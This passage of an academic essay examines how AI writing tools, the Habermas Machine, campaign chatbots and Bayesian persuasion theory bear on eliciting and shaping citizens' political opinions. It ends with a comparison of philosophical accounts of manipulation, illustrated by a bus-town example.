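An assistant can also misrepresent people without changing their minds. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the UK to write a paragraph on each of three political proposals. An LLM wrote another version from the person's rating, bullet points or paragraph, and the researchers asked the person to edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people, who were told nothing about AI, then read the paragraphs and judged what the writers thought and what they were like.

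With AI, writers seemed more alike, 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. The distortions shrank but did not disappear when the LLM only rewrote a finished paragraph. Writers edited 23% of the AI versions and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time, although most said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, telling writers about the distortions made no reliable difference.

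The AI version may not always have been less accurate than the writer's own paragraph. When Röttger and colleagues compared the two, about half of the writers who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better. Someone who writes hesitantly may still have a firm view. But AI raised apparent confidence by about 18 points among the writers who had seemed least sure, and by less than three among those who had seemed most sure. A council reading letters written with AI would find it harder to tell residents who have made up their minds from those who are wavering.

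The researchers partly remedied this by having the LLM write several drafts and using other models, trained on readers' ratings, to choose the one closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. Companies that compete for users therefore have little reason to adopt this method.

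### Defending answers they never gave

Showing people what a system has recorded and asking whether it is right is an unreliable safeguard, because people often fail to notice when their answers have been changed. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden call this "choice blindness". In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), they used a trick survey form to reverse two of each participant's answers to moral questions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

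Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, ran an experiment on voters during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Each person answered 12 questions on which the left and right coalitions disagreed, such as whether to raise petrol taxes. Meanwhile, the experimenter secretly filled in a copy that favoured the other coalition and stuck it over the original answers. The experimenter then asked the person to explain some of the answers, tallied which coalition the answers favoured, and asked again how the person intended to vote.

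The 113 people with altered forms corrected only 22% of the false answers they had to explain, and just one of them suspected a trick. The experimenters could give 92% of them a total score that conflicted with their original position, and all of these people accepted it as their own. Voting intentions moved 15.9 millimetres towards the false score on a 100-millimetre line, compared with 1.7 millimetres towards the true score among people with unaltered forms. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of voters were open to switching sides, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% switched from one side to the other.

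The changes can last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) altered people's answers on a tablet and asked the same questions again about a week later. Opinions had shifted towards the false answers, and considerably more so among people who had explained why they held the false view than among those who had only confirmed it.

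Votes seem harder to change than opinions on single policies. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the Swedish experiment before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. People again missed more than half of the altered answers, but none of the 56 who took part face to face switched candidates. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) altered the ratings that people in the United States gave Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, making them look more moderate. In their first experiment, 94% of people justified their supposed moderation, but the gap between their later ratings of the two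 candidates' competence was as large as the control group's.

These experiments used sleight of hand and simple software, not LLMs, but they are directly relevant to AI interviewers and delegates. A resident's confirmation is weak evidence that an LLM has recorded her view correctly. If it wrongly records that she supports plan B, asking her why she supports it, as a good interviewer would, may even lead her to support it.

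### The Habermas Machine

Some AI tools ask groups to agree on a shared text. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
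2. An LLM writes a set of candidate group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. A second LLM predicts from each person's opinion how much that person would agree with each candidate. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each person.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks the best candidates.
5. The group members rank the candidates they are shown, and write critiques of the winner.
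6. The machine writes and selects revised statements, using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The members rank these too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. The DeepMind team trained the first LLM on statements that participants had rated highly, and the second on rankings from earlier participants.

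The Schulze method compares the candidates two at a time. Suppose the machine has three candidates for five residents of the bus town:

| Predicted ranking | Residents 1 and 2 | Resident 3 | Residents 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Keep fares low | More buses without higher fares | More buses, even with higher fares |
| Second | More buses without higher fares | Keep fares low | More buses without higher fares |
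| Third | More buses, even with higher fares | More buses, even with higher fares | Keep fares low |

"More buses without higher fares" beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins, even though only one resident ranks it first. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method in effect ignores the narrowest of the three wins.

Zaghouani (2026) reports in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* that the experiments involved more than 5,700 participants, more than 56% of whom preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The machine also took seconds, compared with minutes for the human mediators. Tests with parts of the system removed showed that the simulated election contributed most to its success. Revised statements won more approval than first drafts, and Tessler and colleagues say the extra time participants spent does not explain this.

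Groups were less divided on the issue afterwards. Tessler and colleagues accept that this means some people changed their beliefs.

### Finding common ground or creating it

The DeepMind team describes the machine as helping people find common ground, which suggests that the common ground already existed. That could be true in the bus example. All five residents might have accepted more buses without higher fares if anyone had proposed it, and the machine would have revealed this without changing anyone's views. High approval for a statement fits this account, but the narrowing of division does not, because finding an existing overlap would leave people's positions unchanged.

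But narrowing does not prove that anyone was pressured. Resident 1 may have learned from the statement that night workers are stranded and decided that buses matter more than she had thought. Or she may have seen the group's name on the statement and moved towards its position to fit in.

After the critiques, the machine gave minority views more weight in its statements than their numbers justified, which counts against the simplest worry, that it just writes down what the majority wants. But this doesn't show whose views changed. In a representative UK sample, separate groups shifted in the same direction on certain topics. Either one side had better arguments on those topics, or the LLM's wording tended to favour one side. An experiment could test this by giving similar groups statements from LLMs with different political leanings.

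Zaghouani summarises several critics who object to the aim itself. Volpe argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, and that pursuing it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing the training data, the voting rule and the target each means taking a position on what deliberation is for. In the bus example, the winning statement doesn't mention who will pay for the extra buses. A system that rewards agreement tends to favour such statements, and the residents may leave thinking they have settled something.

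Zaghouani proposes that every statement should include a line naming the conflicts that remain. Participants could also challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and software could rewrite a clause without one person's contribution to check whether that contribution had made a difference. These are good ideas, but nobody has tested them on real groups yet. The choice-blindness results also suggest that many participants would not notice a clause that misrepresented them.

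### Deliberative polling

Fishkin's deliberative polls openly change opinions. Participants, usually 200 to 500 of them, answer a survey before and after studying and discussing an issue. Organisers consider the second answers better because they come closer to considered judgement, so they want the report *r* to match the later view *y*, not the earlier view *x*.

Zaghouani cites Fishkin's finding that about 70% of participants change their views when they believe their voice matters. This figure is hard to interpret on its own. In Converse's interviews, about 35% of people took a different side the second time, without an organised discussion in between. The share also depends on how big a move counts as a change. A comparison group that takes both surveys but skips the discussion would show how much of the change the discussion caused.

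Participants fill in the final survey individually, and organisers do not ask them to agree on a text. A deliberative poll can therefore count as a success even if participants end up further apart, whereas a tool that selects statements by how much agreement they are expected to win does better when people converge.

The harder problem is that most citizens do not take part. Suppose 300 residents of the bus town deliberate and 60% of them end up supporting plan B, while the town as a whole still prefers A by 600 to 400. The participants' verdict is a reasonable guess at what residents would think if they all had time to study the plans. But if the council built B on that basis, it would be acting on a view that most residents do not hold and may never hold. Publishing the arguments that changed participants' minds and then holding a vote would be easier to justify.

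Fishkin describes this as a "trilemma" between including everyone, treating them equally and having them deliberate. Tessler and colleagues hope that AI mediation will ease it by letting far more people deliberate at once. But their evidence comes from small groups, and a system that reached the whole town would expose everyone to any slant in the LLM.

### A four-group experiment

Comparing people's answers before and after a conversation cannot show what the conversation did. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 336 Americans to rate their support for defence spending from 1 to 8, before and after talking with a chatbot that framed the facts to favour cuts, to favour increases or neutrally. The neutral chatbot gives a useful comparison, but everyone took the first survey, so the study cannot isolate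 that survey's effect. It may have started people thinking about defence, or made them stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

A four-group experiment solves this problem. Psychologists call it a Solomon design, after Richard Solomon, who proposed it in 1949. Researchers randomly divide people into four groups, so that half take a first survey and half do not, and half of each have the AI conversation. Everyone takes the final survey. The figures in this table are invented, and show average support for bus plan B in the final survey, from 0 to 100:

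| | AI conversation | No conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 57 | 44 | 13 |
| No first survey | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Difference | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The 40 is the best estimate of what residents think when nobody has surveyed or talked to them beforehand. The first survey alone raised support by 44 − 40 = 4 points, and the conversation alone raised it by 50 − 40 = 10 points. Among residents who took the survey first, the conversation raised support by 57 − 44 = 13 points, so the survey made the conversation 3 points more effective.

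Suppose average support in the first survey was also 40. A researcher who followed only the people who completed every step would see support rise from 40 to 57, and might credit the conversation with all 17 points, although on its own it accounts for ten.

The same experiment can distinguish measuring views from changing them. Suppose an AI interviewer reports each resident's view at the end of the conversation, and its reports average 49 among people who skipped the first survey. Those people's own answers in the final survey average 50, while residents who never spoke to the AI average 40. The AI measured people's views accurately after it had changed them. A council that checked its reports only against the interviewees' later answers would miss the change.

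Such experiments need many people. If the bus town divided all 1,000 of its voters among the four groups, and opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 4.4 points for a difference between two groups and 6.2 points for the extra effect of combining the survey and the conversation. The ten-point effect would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but the four-point and three-point effects could be chance. Reducing the larger margin to below three points would require about 1,100 people in each group.

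Averages can also hide movement in opposite directions. Wise and colleagues report that over half of the liberals who talked with the chatbot favouring increases resisted it and reinforced their original position, as did a third of the conservatives who talked with the one favouring cuts. Researchers should therefore compare the spread of opinions in each group as well as the average. If a mediator like the Habermas Machine replaced the interviewer, this comparison would also show whether the mediator reduced division.

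### When should the later answer count?

Even a perfect experiment would show only that the conversation moved residents ten points towards plan B, not why. If they moved because they learned how long hospital cleaners wait for the night bus, the council should probably prefer the later answers.

Choice blindness is the easiest case to judge. The Swedish participants changed their views because of a false belief about what they had written on a form, and what they had written has no bearing on whether petrol taxes should go up. Many of them gave knowledgeable and coherent arguments for their new positions. So people can defend a view, or accept it as their own, without having come to it in a legitimate way. This weakens any defence that relies mainly on how many of an AI tool's users approve of the result.

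Biased autocomplete is a harder case because its suggestions contained real arguments. People writing about the death penalty, for example, saw the serious argument that it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. But the researchers had chosen the conclusion beforehand, and the assistant would have steered writers towards it whatever they cared about. People who thought they were getting help with their typing also had no reason to look for the other side's arguments.

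A deliberative poll does better on both counts, provided that supporters of both plans have checked the briefing materials. Participants know they will hear arguments intended to change their minds, and the organisers have not decided in which direction. The Habermas Machine falls in between, because its users know it is designed to find agreement but cannot see why it produced one statement and not another.

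Telling people what a tool does is necessary because it lets them refuse the tool. But it does little for those who go on to use it, since the writers who received a warning shifted as much as the others. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help. A council could ask residents to do the same and keep both versions, so that it has a record of what they thought before they used AI. But writing their thoughts down may itself change what residents say later, as the first survey did in the invented example.

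## Does knowing what citizens want make them easier to persuade?

A council can use an accurate survey of what residents care about to choose a policy, or to win support for one it has already chosen. If the survey shows that most residents want low fares, the council can choose a plan that keeps fares low, or it can stick with a plan that has higher fares and print leaflets about its discount for pensioners.

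### Polls and crafted talk

American politicians were using polls to sell their policies long before LLMs existed. In *Politicians Don't Pander*, Jacobs and Shapiro (2000) studied the fight over President Clinton's health care reform in 1993 and 1994 and the Republican programme in Congress that followed. They found that the White House and party leaders mostly chose policies that they and their allies favoured, then used polls and focus groups to find the words, symbols and arguments that would win the public over. Jacobs and Shapiro call this "crafted talk" and say it was meant to let politicians enact the policies they preferred and still get re-elected. Two pollsters, the Republican Frank Luntz and Clinton's adviser Dick Morris, admitted that politicians used polls to change the argument for a programme rather than the programme itself.

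Crafted talk mostly worked by "priming", or stressing the standards politicians want people to apply. For example, Republicans talked about "big government" to remind people of their unease about government. In Zaller and Feldman's terms, priming brings forward considerations that people already hold, and polls are a good way to find out what those are.

This shows that politicians believed polls would help them persuade people, but they were often wrong. Support for Clinton's health plan fell by about 20 percentage points between September 1993 and the following summer, even though the White House had tracked opinion carefully. Jacobs and Shapiro think overconfidence in crafted talk led both parties to promote policies most people did not want. Crafted talk worked better against a proposal than for one, because opponents only had to make people uncertain. It could change how people saw a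 specific proposal but was unlikely to change their values. Jacobs and Shapiro also accept that public opinion sometimes influenced policy, as when the government raised the minimum wage in 1996.

Politicians also adjust their words for individuals, even when they know little about them. US senators tailored their replies to constituents when they knew only each person's position on one issue, according to *Neil Malhotra*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about the political economist's research.

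### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns need time to turn a poll into a leaflet, but in the 2026 US midterms some used LLMs that could ask a voter what she cared about and reply with an argument in the same text conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording voters' concerns and in some cases trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used them although he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI". He said that his campaign wanted people to feel listened to and that this was another way to do it.

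The company Convos texted more than 1 million voters before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, on behalf of a group that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. More than 10,000 conversations followed in under three weeks. Deseret News (2026) reports that Convos trained its chatbot on Taylor's record and positions and can tell campaigns which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often. Its co-founder, Tom Carroll, calls the chatbot "just as much a tool for the voter", because anyone who gets a text can reply with a question.

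Few voters have long conversations with these chatbots. Marty Santalucia, whose company Vector Political sells a similar service, told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. A campaign that texted 100,000 people could expect 500 to 2,000 conversations of that length. Taylor won easily, and Convos had only about one conversation for every 100 people it texted, so the chatbot probably did not decide the result.

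The information a campaign collects could matter more than the conversations themselves. NPR reports that campaigns use the information chatbots collect about each voter to shape later messages, so complaints from 10,000 people could influence advertisements that millions see. But people who reply to a campaign's texts are not a random sample, and a campaign that treated them as one might spend money answering complaints that most voters do not share.

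Campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell a voter in the first message that she is texting with a virtual assistant. That disclosure may not tell her that the campaign will use her answers to decide what to say next. A resident who says in a council survey that she worries about fares expects her answer to reach the council. She may not expect a candidate's chatbot that asks the same question to pass her answer to the campaign.

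Campaigns can also test their messages without contacting any voters. Republican strategists use a platform called Aaru to poll simulated citizens and predict how real ones will respond to advertisements, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*. Its users say it represents an area's voters well and is much faster and cheaper than a poll. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) argues that using AI to interpret opinion data continues the long shift towards data-driven polling. But simulated citizens can be badly wrong about particular groups. Qi and colleagues found that Claude tripled the gap between men's and women's votes. A campaign that used such a simulation to write advertisements for women might be appealing to a stereotype.

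### Two theories of information

Economists have separate theories for getting information from people and for giving it to them. The first, mechanism design, is the study of rules that lead people to reveal what only they know. Suppose the council auctions an old bus depot using sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but not the price she would pay, so she does best to bid exactly what the depot is worth to her, and the council learns her valuation.

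Bayesian persuasion is the study of how to influence people by choosing what information they get. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the results honestly. The judge knows the prosecutor's aim and interprets the results correctly, yet the prosecutor can still get more convictions by designing the investigation well.

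The same calculation applies to the bus town. A voter thinks the probability that plan B is good for the town is 0.3, and she will support it if that probability rises to at least 0.5. The company behind plan B commissions a study. The company can design the study however it likes, but everyone can see the design and it must publish the result.

Without a study, she opposes the plan. If the study were perfectly accurate, she would support the plan whenever it was good, which is 30% of the time. The company can do better with a study that always endorses a good plan and endorses a bad one with probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an endorsed plan is good is

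0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7*q* is no more than 0.3, so the company sets *q* to 3/7. The study then endorses the plan with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and she supports it 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 such plans, the results would be:

| | Study endorses | Study rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Bad plans | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

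No other study would make her more likely to support the plan. The beliefs she might hold after seeing a study's result must average to her current belief, 0.3. If she supports the plan with probability *P*, and only when she believes it is good with probability at least 0.5, that average is at least 0.5*P*. So 0.5*P* cannot exceed 0.3, and *P* cannot exceed 0.6.

Nobody has lied to the voter, but the study has not helped her. With it, she correctly supports 300 good plans and opposes 400 bad ones, so she is right about 700 of the 1,000. She would also have been right about 700 if she had opposed every plan.

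Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader cannot distort or hide the result. That is a strong assumption for a campaign chatbot, which chooses its claims as it goes along. Some of those claims are false, and people are poor at spotting the false ones. If the company secretly rigged its study to favor every plan, voters who trusted the study would support every plan.

### Does it help to ask first?

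The company could choose *q* only because it knew the voter's threshold was 0.5. Suppose instead that half of voters are "willing" and support plan B if they believe the probability that it is good is at least 0.4, while the other half are "wary" and need at least 0.6. All of them start at 0.3. An endorsement from the study above would raise their estimate to 0.5, which would persuade the willing voters but not the wary ones.

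If the company knew each voter's threshold, it could show her a study designed for that threshold. The same calculation gives maximum support of 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75% from willing voters and 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 50% from wary ones. Out of 1,000 plans, the study for willing voters would endorse 450 of the 700 bad ones, and the study for wary voters would endorse 200.

The company might try to learn the thresholds by asking. *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) describes a persuader who offers a menu with a different source of information for each type of person, asks each person her type, and commits to giving her the matching source. But a willing voter who understood the menu would claim to be wary, because the study for wary voters endorses every good plan and 250 fewer bad ones, which makes it more useful to her. Everyone would then see that study, and the company would do no better than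 if it had published it for all.

| What the company does | Support from willing voters | Support from wary voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes everyone's threshold is 0.5 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Learns from a poll that there are two equal groups, and publishes one study | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Asks each voter her threshold, and voters answer strategically | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Already knows each voter's threshold | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |

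In this example, the company gains a lot from an anonymous poll that shows how thresholds vary across the town. Asking each voter about her own threshold helps the company further only if she answers honestly.

Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) proved in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* that this holds much more generally. In their model, a plan has a quality *ω* between 0 and 1, and each person gives up an amount *r*, known only to her, by supporting it. She gets *ω* − *r* if she supports the plan and zero if she does not. The persuader knows how *r* is distributed across people but not any one person's *r*, and cannot pay people to reveal it.

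Kolotilin and colleagues' proof has four main steps:

1. Whichever item on the menu a person chooses, her expected benefit is a straight-line function of *r*, and the line falls more steeply the more often that item leads her to support the plan.
2. She chooses the item that is best for her. The benefit *U*(*r*) of a person with cost *r* is therefore the highest of many straight lines, which makes it a convex curve (one that never bends downwards).
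3. The curve must lie between what people would get with no information, max(E[*ω*] − *r*, 0), and what they would get with full information, E[max(*ω* − *r*, 0)]. A single public study can produce any convex curve between these limits.
4. The slope of the curve at *r* shows how often a person with that cost supports the plan. The persuader cares only about this and about people's benefit, so any menu that gives the same curve as a public study is worth exactly as much to the persuader.

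The proof requires that people choose between only two actions, that their benefit rises linearly with the plan's quality, and that their private costs are unrelated to that quality.

Kolotilin and colleagues also work out which public message is best for the persuader. For many common distributions of costs, including the bell curve, the persuader should reveal the plan's exact quality if it is below some cutoff, and otherwise say only that it is above the cutoff. Under their assumptions, a government that controls the media should close every outlet except the most supportive ones. It gains nothing more by tailoring news to what each citizen reports about herself, so it could plan its censorship using only an anonymous survey.

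### When asking does help

People do not always answer strategically. Someone who tells a campaign's chatbot that she worries about fares may just want an answer about fares, without thinking about how the campaign will use what she says. If all the voters in the example were this open, the company would win 62.5% support instead of 50%. It could gain the same advantage by buying data that revealed their thresholds. So the theorem is little reassurance about campaigns that already know a voter's type or that hide why they are asking.

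Asking can also be worthwhile when residents have more than two options. In a supplement, Kolotilin and colleagues construct a case with three actions, which in the bus town might be opposing plan B, voting for it or volunteering for the campaign. Suppose the company cares only about getting volunteers. It can offer some residents extra information that helps them decide whether to vote for the plan, in return for information about volunteering that is less useful to them and more favourable to the company. They accept because the extra help is worth more to them than what they lose. The company could not make this trade with a single public study. Real campaigns ask people to vote, donate, volunteer and talk to their neighbours, so the two-action condition is a serious limitation.

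Asking can help even with two actions if the plan has three or more possible levels of quality and people's benefits do not rise in a straight line with quality. The theorem always holds when there are only two levels, such as "good" and "bad", which is why it applies to the willing and wary voters.

### Why personalisation adds so little

The theorem does not fit the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues well enough to explain why personalising an LLM's arguments added only 0.43 points to their effect. The researchers gave the LLM what participants had already said about their views, so it was closer to a company that knows each voter's threshold than to one that has to ask. In that situation, the theory allows personalisation to help.

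The more likely explanation is still that the same arguments work on most people. Knowing each voter's group would raise support by only about 1.2 percentage points if the two groups had thresholds of 0.49 and 0.51, compared with 12.5 points if the thresholds were 0.4 and 0.6. In both the theorem and the experiments, personal information seems to add little to a well-chosen general message, but for different reasons.

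The experiments also used personal information only to change what the LLM says to someone already talking to it. A campaign can also use the information to decide whom to talk to. Suppose the company has the budget for 100 conversations in the bus town. If it picks residents at random, about 60 will support plan A and the rest will already agree with the company. If it has asked everyone beforehand which plan they prefer, it can hold all 100 conversations with supporters of plan A, and should win over about two-thirds more people with the same arguments.

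Knowing what citizens want probably makes them easier to persuade, mainly because it helps campaigns choose their general message and their audience. Regulators who worry only about messages tailored to individuals would miss both uses. An anonymous summary of residents' views, even if published for good reasons, would help the company choose its message as much as it helps the council choose a policy.

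### Choosing the distribution of opinion

In these models, the persuader wants one decision. A government that expects to make many decisions may care more about future public opinion. *Polarization by Design*, by the economist Nadav Kunievsky, models leaders who can pay to change the share of the public that supports a policy. Kunievsky finds that a single group of leaders, whether they are selfish or want what is best for everyone, never pushes opinion towards consensus and often pushes it towards an even split.

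In each period, the leaders learn which of two policies they now prefer, and this may differ from the one they preferred before. They can enact it only if at least half of the public supports it. Changing opinion costs money, and the cost rises faster than the size of the change, so moving 20% of people costs more than twice as much as moving 10%. Opinion then stays where the leaders put it until they pay to move it again.

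Suppose the leaders of the bus town gain 100 from getting their way, and shifting support by *x* percentage points costs *x*²/4. This year they prefer plan A, which 65% of residents support. Next year, the last one they care about, there is an even chance that they will prefer plan B. They already have their majority, so it might seem that they should do nothing. These are their expected costs:

| Support for plan A after this year | Cost this year | Cost next year if they switch to B | Expected total |
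|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (do nothing) | 0 | 56.25 | 28.1 |
| 60% | 6.25 | 25 | 18.75 |
| 50% | 56.25 | 0 | 56.25 |

The leaders' best choice is to spend money reducing support for a policy they currently favour. They need only half of the residents to agree with them, so the extra 15% add nothing this year and would be expensive to win back next year if the leaders change their position. This happens because of majority rule, since a leader who gained from every extra supporter would have a reason to keep them. Kunievsky proves that leaders who expect to stay in power indefinitely never move opinion further from an even split, and that they leave it there once it is evenly split.

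"Polarisation" in this model means only that the public is closely divided. A town that splits 50–50 between two bus plans is as polarised as it can be, even if nobody minds much which plan wins. The model leaves out extreme views and hostility between the two sides, which are what many people worry about when they talk about polarisation.

Cheaper persuasion makes leaders more willing to divide people in advance. If persuasion cost four times as much in the example, reducing support to 60% would have an expected cost of 75. Doing nothing would have an expected cost of only 50, because leaders would have an even chance of losing the 100 and would not pay to reverse opinion next year, so they would leave opinion alone. Once persuasion is cheap enough for them to act, making it even cheaper does not change the target of 60%. Kunievsky also proves that each shift is larger when persuasion is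 cheaper, but the proof varies only the cost of acting today and holds the value of each future position fixed, while cheaper persuasion would change that value too. In simulations that allow for this, leaders step in from a much wider range of starting points, as in the bus town.

Competition can reverse the result. Suppose two groups of leaders with opposite preferences take turns in power. An evenly divided public is risky for the current leaders because their rivals can easily win it over. The current leaders may prefer to push support to a point where their rivals would not find it worthwhile to overturn it, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". With the costs in the example, that point is 70%. Halving the cost of persuasion would raise it to about 78%, so leaders who still wanted a lock would need a broader consensus. If the cost fell below *x*²/25, the rivals would gain by overturning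 even unanimous support, and no lock would be possible. In Kunievsky's simulations of two rivals, opinion converges on an even split when the cost of persuasion is low enough.

The evidence so far suggests that AI has made persuasion somewhat cheaper. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports two experiments that put the cost of persuasion with LLM chatbots at $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for equally persuasive traditional methods. The experiments also found that traditional methods are currently easier to use on a large scale. On this evidence, leaders are still far from being able to choose public opinion as they please.

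The results also depend on leaders being unsure what they will want later. A company that will always want plan B has no reason to keep residents open to plan A. Kunievsky finds that when leaders' current preference is likely to last, better forecasting, which AI might also provide, gives them less reason to divide people.

Leaders also need to know where opinion stands. The bus town's leaders stop at 60% because they can see exactly how many residents support plan A. If they had to rely on a poll that could be off by several points, leaders who wanted a bare majority would have to aim higher to avoid falling short. So a government would need to elicit preferences accurately to divide the public as precisely as the model assumes.

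The weakest assumption is probably that leaders' changes to public opinion last. In the debating experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of AI's effect disappeared within five to ten months. If support for plan A drifted back from 60% to 65% before next year's decision, the leaders would have wasted their campaign. They would do better to wait until they knew which plan they wanted and run their campaign just before the vote.

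## Does manipulation stop a vote from expressing the voter's values?

An election is a form of elicitation with unusually strong safeguards. Officials may not alter a ballot, ask a leading question or guess how an absent voter would have voted. But these rules protect only the last step, from the voter's choice to the count. If the pensioner wants lower fares and a company falsely convinces her that bus plan B has them, she will vote for B. Officials will then accurately record her vote for the plan with higher fares.

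Manipulation can therefore stop a vote from expressing the voter's values, but it does not always do so, and influence that is not manipulative can have the same effect. A neighbour's honest mistake could mislead the pensioner as badly as a lie.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Most definitions treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Philosophers have not agreed on a definition.

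In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence over someone's decisions. A persuader appeals openly to a person's ability to decide, and a coercer leaves her only one acceptable option, but in both cases she knows what is happening. In one of their examples, a man loves martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of him are only tempting him, because he can see what they are doing. Other friends, who know that he worries about his weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. They have manipulated him, even though he agrees that he should drink less.

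The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though these are hard to miss. This definition excludes them, and Susser and colleagues accept that. They think that someone who gives in to an obvious guilt trip either could not resist it, which makes it coercion, or acted for a bad reason.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. By this definition, even an open influence can be manipulative. Suppose a habit raises the risk of dying from heart disease from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, and officials warn that it triples the risk. The warning is true, but Sunstein considers it mildly manipulative because the word "triples" frightens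 people who would not be worried by the actual numbers.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone who operates another person's "psychological levers". The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what a person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from the setting he himself thinks is ideal. Manipulation therefore depends on the speaker's intention, as lying does. Describing starving children in vivid detail is not manipulative if the speaker wants the listener to give their suffering the weight he thinks it deserves.

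In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2022), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano defines wrongful manipulation in a way meant to be useful for thinking about democracy. He says that one person wrongfully manipulates another by knowingly relying on a flaw in her reasoning that she does not notice or cannot correct. Without the flaw, she would have gone in a direction the manipulator did not want. The flaw could be a false premise, a burst of fear or a hasty conclusion.

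### A true leaflet and a false claim

Suppose the company behind plan B sends the pensioner a leaflet which says that a weekly ticket will cost less under plan B than it does today. This is true, but the leaflet leaves out that the ticket would cost less still under plan A. Now suppose that the company instead tells her that plan B has lower fares than plan A, which is false. The four accounts give these verdicts on whether she has met with manipulation:

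| Account | True but one-sided leaflet | False claim by someone who knows it is false | False claim by someone who believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Only if the company hides its role or its purpose | Yes | No |
| Sunstein: too little deliberation | To some degree | Yes, or a close relative of it | No |
| Noggle: levers moved away from their ideals | Yes, if the company thinks plan A's fares are relevant to her choice | Yes | No |
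| Christiano: knowing use of flawed reasoning | Yes, if the company expects her to conclude that B is cheaper than A | Yes | No |

They disagree about the leaflet. Susser and colleagues stress that true information can be used to manipulate people, but they also think people can act competently on reliable assumptions about who is trying to influence them and why. The pensioner can assume that a leaflet with the company's logo is one-sided, whereas a leaflet that looks like an information sheet from the council exploits her trust in the council. This distinction is useful but seems too lenient on the leaflet with the logo, because she can know that something is missing and still not know plan A's fares.

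Sunstein says it is hard to complain of manipulation when someone is "just providing the facts", unless the disclosure fixes people's attention on one of many aspects of a situation. In the Next Big Idea Club's *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, he also lists hiding crucial information as a form of trickery. The leaflet probably counts as manipulation, though the word "sufficiently" leaves room to argue about how much a campaign has to disclose.

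Noggle's account covers deliberate omissions. In one of his examples, a charity collects money for a good cause without mentioning that much of it pays for overheads, including large salaries. Christiano's account best explains what is wrong with the leaflet. The leaflet works only if the pensioner jumps from "cheaper than today" to "cheaper than plan A", and the company is relying on her to make that mistake.

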